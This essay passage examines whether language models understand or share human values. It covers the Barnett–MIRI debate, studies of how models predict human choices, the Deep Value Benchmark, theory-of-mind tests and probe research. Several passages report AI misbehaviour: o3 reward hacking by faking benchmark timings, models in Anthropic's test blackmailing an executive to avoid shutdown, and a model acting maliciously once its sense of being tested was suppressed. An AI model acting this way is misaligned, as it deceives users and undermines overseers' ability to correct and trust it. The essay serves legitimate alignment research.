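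Dillion and colleagues were defending earlier work by some of the same researchers, and they accept that their adjustment could hide real weaknesses. People may disagree most about the scenarios that are hardest to judge, so adjusting for disagreement also partly adjusts for difficulty. With only 30 pairs of sentences, a gap of 0.44 could also be real. Their results still make it unlikely that the high correlations depend on familiar sentences. They did not test rewording that keeps the same meaning, such as the change from "tell his wife" to "keep it from his wife", where the advice ought to stay the same.

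### What prediction shows about the need for a human-like mind

On its own, this evidence counts strongly against the claim that predicting people requires human drives. A system that has never been hungry or craved anything can come close to people's average moral ratings, and GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. But these systems had read an enormous amount of human writing, so their success is little evidence of how well a mind could predict people if it could only watch them from outside, like Armstrong's alien.

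Critics of Centaur object to it as a theory of the mind, but their arguments also weaken the claim that learning human values requires human-like cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that matching human behaviour is no evidence of human mechanisms, since an aeroplane flies without working like a bird. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that all 160 experiments are the same task for Centaur, which is to continue a story about a person. If these critics are right, a system that does not think like a person predicted people's choices better than models that psychologists had built to describe human thinking. If they are wrong, Centaur may have picked up some human-like processes in training, and its success would not count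 against the claim.

This evidence does less to weaken the argument from shared assumptions, which allows that a very different mind could predict people. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a model could predict every cigarette the smoker will smoke without determining whether he wants to quit.

Tests of how people interpret each other are more relevant to that argument. Armstrong holds that a misreading is a departure from people's shared way of reading each other. If so, a model that predicted people's interpretations perfectly would make no errors. In Wu and Dreher's experiment, a small test of this kind, the five models' answers mostly matched people's judgment that the doctor was right to report the fraud, but differed from people's answers about what the doctor wanted.

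## The dispute over whether language models have learned human values

Language models can often predict which acts people will condemn, but AI researchers disagree about how much this matters. Matthew Barnett started one long argument in 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned for years that advanced AI would be very hard to make safe. All three replied in the comments.

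### What Barnett argued

Yudkowsky once illustrated the problem with a story about a genie. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out of it. The man also wanted her alive and unhurt, but he didn't include that in his wish. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room.

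Barnett's argument is about value specification, which means producing a function that programmers can use to score outcomes roughly as ordinary people would. He does not claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand what people want. An AI that understood people's values might still not provide such a function, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what its users meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett expected that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

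Suppose a programmer wants a system to help the smoker quit. If she tells it only to minimise the number of cigarettes he smokes, it will rank locking him in his flat above buying him patches. If a language model rates buying patches at 85 out of 100 and locking him in at 2, she can train the system on those ratings without listing everything wrong with imprisonment.

Getting a system to care about such ratings is a separate problem from producing them, and Barnett did not say that GPT-4 had solved it. He argued that MIRI had presented both problems as hard, and that producing the ratings now looked easier. A year later, he restated his point more simply, saying that many people had expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to the letter, but that language models usually act on what the user intended.

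The historical record is mixed. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which supports Barnett. Bensinger answered that MIRI used the cauldron as a toy problem to show that nobody could write a formal description of an agent that fills it and then stops, not to forecast how real machines would behave.

Barnett's account matches what some other researchers remember, but not all. In a separate discussion with Barnett, Rohin Shah said that when he joined the field in 2017 he thought the task was to construct a function for an AI to maximise, and that this was clearly a mistake. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, said he had always expected AIs to be good at predicting people's ratings long before they became dangerous.

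### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions. He said he had not expected since 1996 that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it means there is more to get right when someone tries to give an AI those values.

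A commenter called TekhneMakre summarised the disagreement, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. In it, Yudkowsky holds that human values are a small target that an AI is unlikely to hit by chance, while Barnett holds that a programmer can now point to that target with one short line of code that asks a language model what is good. Bensinger objected that code that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers the same question would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make an AI safe.

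Another reader thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the telephone would lack the context of a decision, could not absorb all of it, and would be too slow to consult about every choice. This reader thought a language model built into the system would have none of these limitations.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, asked Barnett whether he was proposing that programmers ask a model if each outcome is good and train a second system on its answers. Barnett said this was basically his proposal and gave it a better than even chance of working. But he assumed a solution to inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system adopt the goal it was trained on. Kokotajlo replied that this sounded like almost the whole problem.

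Bensinger also argued that it is harder to make a system care about people than to make it understand them. Training tends to correct false beliefs about people because they lead to bad predictions, and the habits of reasoning behind them will probably cause mistakes in other subjects too. But a system that doesn't care about people can be just as good at astronomy or economics. A commenter called 1a3orn answered that programmers choose what to correct, and that if half of the training examples reward good conduct, the system will be corrected for bad conduct as often as for bad predictions.

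Bensinger replied that this corrects only what the system does. Suppose one program aims at the smoker's welfare and another aims only at high ratings from its trainers. Both will advise his colleague not to offer him a cigarette, so both will receive the same reward. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, except that people are now the observers and cannot infer the AI's wants from its behaviour.

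The same problem makes it hard to show that a model does not care. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, agreed with MIRI's general position but thought current models do care about people's preferences to some degree. He worried about whether much more powerful systems would keep caring in new situations and under pressure.

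### Whether everyday questions test the hard part

Soares raised a different objection, about specification itself. He gave the example of a woman in labour who needs to get to hospital but whose car has a flat tyre. He argued that a model that suggests calling an ambulance has not shown much, because the hard part is finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a very capable system pursues them as far as it can. In his view, answers to ordinary dilemmas do not identify such concepts.

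Errors in a model's ratings of plans matter more when a system searches through more plans. Suppose a model rates plans almost as people would on reflection, but one plan in every thousand is a bad one that it scores above any good plan. An assistant that considers three plans has about a 0.3 percent chance of considering one of these bad plans. A system that uses the same ratings to pick the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans is almost certain to choose one and carry it out.

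Soares did not think ordinary people could name the right concepts directly either. He thought careful people could do it indirectly, for example by describing a process of reflection and asking the AI to aim at whatever conclusions that process would lead to. But he expected much worse results if the AI relied on a language model's picture of human reflection, because small flaws in the picture would grow into large differences in the conclusions. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he did not expect upcoming models trained only on material from before 1991 to invent such an indirect method.

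Barnett thought that this set the standard too high. The genie story is about judgements that any ordinary person would make, so a function that matches an ordinary person's judgement should be enough to answer it. Yudkowsky himself had written that he was not asking for perfect values, only for an AI that would not kill everyone. Barnett also pointed out that MIRI's researchers would rather enhance human intelligence than build a superhuman AI from scratch, although enhanced people would not necessarily have better moral judgement than anyone else. He asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike powers would really destroy the world.

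The commenter Vaniver answered that such a person probably would, unless he was exceptionally good and wise. Being a good neighbour does not make someone a good judge or general, and people have had little practice at governing with unlimited power.

Barnett accepted that errors in human-level ratings might become serious when a superintelligence pushed them to extremes, and he listed this among the problems still to solve. He and Soares therefore agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. A model's ratings are useful progress, as Barnett says, for an assistant that chooses between a few familiar options, but Soares has good reason to doubt them when a system searches far beyond anything people have considered.

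### What each side means by "human values"

Steven Byrnes suggested in a comment that the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. On his reading, Barnett meant what people report when asked about their values or what they would do in various situations, while MIRI meant what people would endorse after an ideal process of reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. A programmer can learn about the first kind by asking GPT-4 or a random passer-by. Byrnes thought that working out the second kind would require an AI to come up with new moral ideas, which he considered about as hard as scientific invention and far beyond GPT-4. He also doubted that the second definition was coherent.

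The two senses often give the same answer. If the smoker says he wants to quit and would still say so after thinking about it for a year, a model that reports his wish is right in both senses. But suppose a new drug could end his craving but would also take away most of his pleasure in food and company. He has never considered this choice, so his answer isn't in any record of what he has said or done. A model could guess what he would say today, but he might conclude something different after reflection.

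Barnett agreed that MIRI's most ambitious goal required values in the second sense. But he noted that Yudkowsky had recommended starting instead with an AI that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Yudkowsky had described even such tasks as difficult to communicate to an AI. Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on this smaller problem, because it usually acts on what people mean and can point out when an instruction is ambiguous.

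Jessica Taylor has used "values" in a third sense, to mean the goals that the human brain actually pursues, which she assumes evolution partly shaped. People can easily misreport these goals, so a system that predicts what they say may learn only what they think they are supposed to say. She suggested using inverse planning to infer the goals from people's actions. A reader replied that upbringing and culture shape people's goals much more than she assumed. If he is right, what people say and write should reveal more about their goals than Taylor thinks.

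### Which premises a competent model refutes

Barnett relies mainly on a system's ability to state human values, since he wants a system that tells people which outcomes are good. Yudkowsky and Bensinger are concerned with whether the system cares about those values. Soares also focuses on stating values, but he means the ones people would endorse on reflection, in a form that remains safe when a powerful system acts on it.

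The argument from shared assumptions ends with the claim that a mind without those assumptions would misread people. A language model that reads people well is consistent with this claim, because it may have learned the assumptions in training. But such a model refutes a stronger claim that some readers might take from the argument, that only a mind built like a human one could have these assumptions.

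The dispute matters more for the argument from motivation, whose second step is that nobody can grasp the content of human values without something that works like human drives and emotions. A language model that has never craved anything can explain why nobody should offer a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit, and why it would be wrong to lock him in his flat. If grasping a value means being able to state it and apply it to ordinary cases, the model is a counterexample to that step.

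A defender of the argument could say that the model only repeats what people have written, but this reply is weaker when the model gives sensible answers about situations nobody has described. The defender could also rely on the third step, which allows that a model of human drives is enough, but would then have to give up the idea that the learner must have feelings of its own.

GPT-4 and later models are also imperfect counterexamples. In Wu and Dreher's experiment, models approved of the same doctor as people did but disagreed with them about what he wanted. The models' ability to make moral judgments is therefore better evidence against the second step than their ability to read motives.

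Barnett does not show, or claim to show, that an AI can care about people without human-like drives. People with psychopathy can understand others while caring little about them. Byrnes's view that an AI would need social drives to care is therefore compatible with everything Barnett says about GPT-4.

### Models that state values and act against them

When Barnett wrote his essay, people used GPT-4 mostly to answer questions. Companies have since given models longer tasks and more freedom to act, which makes it easier to compare a model's answers with its actions.

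METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described one such comparison in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one case, it was supposed to make a program run faster, but it tampered with the timing so that the program appeared fast. When the researchers asked whether this kind of behaviour was what the user intended, o3 answered no ten times out of ten.

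Anthropic found a more alarming example in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical but attempted it anyway. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options and knew of no similar case in ordinary use.

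Both cases support MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. In both, a model failed to follow its users' intentions, though Barnett claimed only that models usually follow them. Neither case refutes his claim about specification, and the first supports it, because o3 correctly judged its own cheating and a programmer could have used that judgement to penalise the cheating.

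It is harder to say what these models cared about. Someone could say that o3 lapsed, as the smoker did, or that it described the user's wishes accurately but didn't care about them. People settle the smoker's case by making assumptions about regret and craving, but they have much less reason to trust those assumptions for a language model.

Some researchers doubt that today's models are a good guide to later ones. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that future AI will differ from current language models and that, unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, it will pursue its goals without caring whether people live or die. He thinks researchers who focus on language models are much too optimistic. If he is right, even a language model that understood people and cared about them would offer little reassurance about future AI.

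Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will give a superintelligence strange, inhuman motives, and that this will lead to disaster. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that such motives would not necessarily lead to disaster.

But Carlsmith also thinks that people will struggle to find out whether a given AI would behave safely. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) describes the central difficulty as the lack of any test that is both safe and direct. Developers can repeatedly ask a model whether it should seize control from people, and it may answer correctly every time, but they cannot safely give it a real opportunity to seize control to see whether it refuses.

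## Where language models get their assumptions about people

A language model that describes a smoker's cigarette as a lapse, as most people would, makes a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no program could derive this assumption from the smoker's behaviour alone. The model might have learned it from the people who wrote its training text, or developed human-like ways of working out what people want. It might only be following familiar patterns of words.

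According to the inheritance explanation, text supplies labelled examples. Novels, advice columns and online forums are full of sentences like "He swore he'd quit, but by Monday he had caved." This sentence records both what the man did and the writer's view that he wanted to quit and failed. Byrnes thought an alien might learn what wanting is from ten such examples, and a language model is trained on vastly more. If models inherit the writers' interpretations, they should interpret people as writers do and repeat writers' common mistakes.

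According to the human-like-process explanation, learning to predict text leads a model to develop processes similar to the ones people use. Keeping track of what each character knows and wants helps people predict how a story continues, and it may help a model too. A model with such processes should be able to handle situations that nobody has written about. It might also show human biases in its own choices.

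The surface-cue explanation is that words such as "swore" and "quit" often come shortly before "caved", so a model can produce the right sentence without representing what anyone wants. If so, the model should make mistakes when someone changes the facts of a familiar story but keeps the wording.

Suppose an actor who has sworn off smoking lights a prop cigarette on stage. A model that relied on surface cues would probably call this a lapse. A model that worked out what the actor was doing, as a person might, would avoid this mistake, but so would one that had learned its interpretations from human writing, if writers had described enough similar cases. These last two processes are harder to tell apart, because few situations are entirely new to a model that has read so much. A single model could also use different processes for different tasks.

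### How rational models expect people to be

An observer who assumes people nearly always choose what is best for them will mistake some of their errors for preferences. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models make this assumption about how people choose between gambles. For example, a person might choose between a certain $5 and a 50 percent chance of $12. The gamble's expected value, its average payoff over many plays, is $6, so anyone who always maximises expected value will take it, but many people would rather have the $5.

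The researchers compared models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what monkeys would do, it predicted less rational behaviour, which was closer to what people had done.

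In a second experiment, models judged how strongly a person's choice of sweets suggested that they liked a particular one. Choosing a sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking the only one available. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also assume that others choose rationally in this task, so both rankings were close to those of a rational model. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the best rational model's (0.74).

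The models therefore matched people's interpretations of each other better than people's actual choices. This fits the inheritance explanation, since writers record their interpretations of other people. Liu and colleagues also suggest that editing removes mistakes from published text, which gives models too flattering a picture of human behaviour. The result fits the human-like-process explanation less well, because GPT-4o followed expected value much more closely than people do even when told to make the choices itself, as a participant would.

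But the format of the questions may have contributed. Each gamble came with exact probabilities and payoffs, as in a textbook exercise, and step-by-step reasoning encourages calculation. Without that reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were less accurate and had a correlation of only 0.28 with the expected-value rule. The same model might predict strictly rational choices in a gamble and still identify a lapse in a story about a smoker.

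Some newer models show a similar tendency in the guessing game studied in *Strategizing with AI* (2025). Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two thirds. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of each other would all pick 0, but real groups pick much higher numbers. If the others average 36, the target is about 24, and a player who picks 5 has overestimated how far they reason.

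HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models overestimated the rationality of both first-year students and experienced scientists, and often lost games as a result. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025, among the models tested. By contrast, Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that models playing against each other reasoned at most about one step ahead, less than human players did in earlier experiments. The opponents may explain the difference, since a model that predicts deep reasoning from people might not predict it from other models.

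Newer models' own choices also tend to follow expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested several of them on choices between a gamble and a certain amount. GPT-5.2 gambled 99 percent of the time when the gamble was worth more than the certain amount and 3 percent when it was worth less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84 and 11 percent. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that successive OpenAI models became more human-like in some ways, such as taking more risks. But their choices also became more predictable than people's, and they came to give losses less weight than gains.

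These results count against the idea that learning from text makes a model choose the way people do, though they do not show what the models would predict about people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose differently from people in a task where learners set their own goals.

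A much broader comparison suggests that models are getting better at matching human judgements but still fall short. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning, including how people attribute beliefs, emotions and blame. On the text-only experiments, the best model accounted for an average of 59 percent of the variation in people's answers, whereas the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the other half's. Larger and newer models did better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics and programming.

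### Copying what people are said to prefer

Reports of other people's choices can influence a model even when those choices reveal nothing about what those people want. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one study, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. Anyone who cared only about value would make these choices, so the choices don't show that people like Tenits better. But when the models then chose between a lottery and a safe amount of money, they favoured safe amounts in the currency people had supposedly preferred.

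This looks like reliance on a surface cue, since the word "prefer" kept appearing next to "Tenits". However, the instructions also stated that people tend to treat the currencies differently, which a human reader might have taken as a hint. The study tested only models, so it does not show whether people would have responded differently.

The researchers also gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The papers' estimates of the weight on losses, relative to equal gains, were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. If someone can toss a coin to win $6 or lose $5, the loss counts as 9.80, 6.55 or 5.35 at those weights, so only a person with the lowest weight should accept. The models became more averse to losses when the paper reported a higher figure, although the text made clear that loss aversion was a bias.

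Labels alone will not teach a model to discount mistakes if it treats behaviour labelled as a mistake as an example to follow. But Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer using only the information in the paper, so some of the copying may have come from following that instruction. The models were also making their own choices, and a model could copy a bias while still correctly describing it as a bias in someone else.

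*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested whether models take more risks when a scenario presents them as losing, as people often do. The effect depended on the sort of gains and losses described. The paper proposes that human judgement is embedded in language, and that models acquire human biases along with the language. This version of the inheritance explanation concerns how models choose rather than how they interpret people.

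### The Deep Value Benchmark

The examples a model sees may fit a value and a surface feature equally well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) describes a patient who always picks doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that understood the patient's reasons would recommend a specialist who explains things well, while one that noticed only that the doctors were family doctors might recommend a family doctor who doesn't.

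The benchmark is designed to create this confusion and then remove it. In one item, a user chooses between AI tools for reviewing legal contracts. In every example given to the model, the user picks a tool that avoids harming people and also adapts to its user. The rejected tool corrects its past errors but always works the same way. So the user might care about avoiding harm, or might just like adaptable tools.

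The test question swaps the surface features, so the tool that avoids harm now always works in the same way, while the tool that corrects past errors adapts. If the model predicts that the user will choose the tool that avoids harm, it has followed the value. A model that guessed at random would make this prediction half the time.

The table shows the percentage of test questions on which each model followed the value when given examples alone, when reasoning step by step, and when told to follow the deeper value.

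| Model | Examples alone | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 21 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 21 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 30 | 36 |

With examples alone, the models averaged 30 percent, and every model scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 25 percent, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling the models to follow the value raised the average only to 33 percent.

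The average barely changed with the number of examples, from 31 percent after five to 30 percent after 20 or 40. Underdetermination would produce this result. Suppose an observer starts out 30 percent confident that the user cares about the value and 70 percent confident that the user cares about the surface feature. Every example is equally likely either way, so after 40 examples the observer is still 30 percent confident. The benchmark therefore measures what a model assumes when the evidence fits both explanations equally well, and these models mostly assumed that the surface feature mattered.

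That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Some people do want adaptable software, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a model should not always predict the choice that fits the value. They also made the value and the surface feature coincide perfectly, which would be rare in ordinary life. Human volunteers checked the materials but did not take the main test, so people might also score below half. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and later ones may do better.

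The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options represented and asked them to match each value to an option. They could recognise a value once someone had named it, but had trouble inferring it from a pattern of choices. This supports a mixed account, in which models learn what values are from text that names them, but rely on surface cues when they have only choices to go on, as an assistant would if it saw what a smoker bought but never heard him talk about quitting.

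### Theory-of-mind tests and altered versions

Researchers have also tested whether models can track what someone else believes. In 2023, Michal Kosinski gave language models stories like those psychologists use with children. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label. A model should predict that she believes the bag contains chocolate. In the version of the study published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

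Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the story could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that she would believe the label. The surface-cue explanation predicts this kind of mistake, because the altered story kept most of the familiar words.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with about 1,900 people on a range of tests about what others think and mean. It did as well as people or better with false beliefs, irony and hints. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it, because it did not say whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it answered well. Its low score therefore came more from caution in answering than from an inability to work out what the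 speaker knew.

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models fell well short of people on several later, harder benchmarks designed specifically for language models. By October 2026, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the leading models matched people on many theory-of-mind tests, though changes in a test's format could still affect their performance. A model can also make a correct prediction and still behave unsuitably. For example, it might state that a colleague doesn't know a meeting has moved, then write her a message that assumes she does.

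*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cautions against concluding from isolated failures that a model lacks an ability altogether. People make systematic mistakes too. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon says, "That's my son." Many people are baffled, although they know that a surgeon can be a woman. A model's mistake about a transparent bag might likewise come from a strong habit that overrides an ability it has.

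### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from a model's answers alone, so some examine its internal activity. A common tool is the linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in one part of the network by fixed weights and adds the results. If the total reliably distinguishes stories in which Sam believes the label from stories in which she doesn't, that part of the network contains information about her belief.

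*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applied this method to two fairly small models reading false-belief stories. The probes could separately recover what the main character believed and what was true. Pushing the models' internal activity in the directions the probes had identified changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions, including kinds of question not used to build the probes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) recovered characters' beliefs in a similar way from a model that processes video.

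A model that relied only on the word "chocolate" would not need to represent Sam's belief separately from the facts. The change in performance also suggests that the models use this information rather than merely contain it. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the representation of a character's belief shifts with changes in wording that should make no difference, while the representation of the true facts is fairly stable. Ullman found a similar sensitivity to wording in models' answers.

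A more recent method looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each pattern of internal activity raises the chance that the model will produce a given word, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the method detected the word "halfway" partway through the count, although the word was not in the request or the answer.

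When the researchers then suppressed these representations in general, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning. During safety tests, some of the representations, such as "fake" and "fictional", showed that the model had identified the situation as a test. Removing these sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before.

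In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour when nobody interrupted also improved, although they had not trained that behaviour. Representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside the model, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

The method also detected emotional concepts, such as "panic" during safety tests. This shows that the model represented panic, but doesn't show that it felt panic. To find out whether the concept affected the model's behaviour, a researcher would have to alter its representation and see what changed, as Gurnee and colleagues did with representations of being tested.

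These results are evidence against the explanation that the model relies only on surface cues, since unspoken concepts affected what it did. They give limited support to the explanation that it uses a human-like process. The researchers compare their findings to global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain makes a small selection of information widely available for reasoning and speech. They found several of the same functions in the model, but do not claim that it has the same architecture. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed during their discussions with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions.

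None of these interventions tested how a model infers what somebody wants. To test this, researchers could have a model read about a man with a cigarette and look for an internal representation that distinguishes "he wants to quit" from "he wants to smoke." They could then alter that representation and see whether the model's advice changed.

### Whether human authorship confirms the original argument

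Defenders of the argument from shared assumptions can accept the inheritance explanation and claim it as support. People wrote the text, so a model that interprets people well does so with assumptions that came from human minds. If nobody had ever interpreted a cigarette as a lapse, the model could not have inherited that interpretation.

This reply is right that language models get their assumptions about people from training text written by people. If Armstrong's alien had written that text, a model would have learned that people are most sincere when they shout in public.

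But the reply shows only that someone had to have human-like cognition, not that the learner must. A sailor can use a tide table without having watched the tide, although somebody had to watch it to make the table. Similarly, the people who wrote about quitting had experienced cravings, or knew people who had, and a model can use what they wrote without craving anything. If a system can get the assumptions from text, the argument gives engineers no reason to build one that thinks like a human.

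A network that only predicts text need not assume that writers tell the truth about people, although a defender might argue that any learner must, because text is only more behaviour. The network can continue the sentence "He swore he'd quit, but" whether or not the result is true of anyone. The assumption enters when developers train the model to give answers that people approve of, or when a user asks what a smoker wants and believes the answer. Human judgement is necessary at these points too, but it comes from the developers and users rather than the model.

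If learning from text gives models human-like processes, defenders of the argument have a better reply. The successful learners would then have human-like cognition, and might succeed because of it. Experiments with probes suggest that representing other people's beliefs helps some models answer questions about those beliefs, but they do not show that every successful learner would need to do this in a human way. And if a network with no body or childhood can develop such processes from text, a mind does not have to be built like a human one to have them.

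A model that learns its assumptions about people from human writing can also learn the writers' mistakes. If it learned about political opponents from writers who wrongly thought those opponents acted out of hatred, it could repeat that mistake, and people who shared it would see nothing wrong with the answer. A system that learned mostly by trial and error, with little human writing to draw on, would be much closer to the position of Armstrong's alien, and the original argument would apply to it more strongly.
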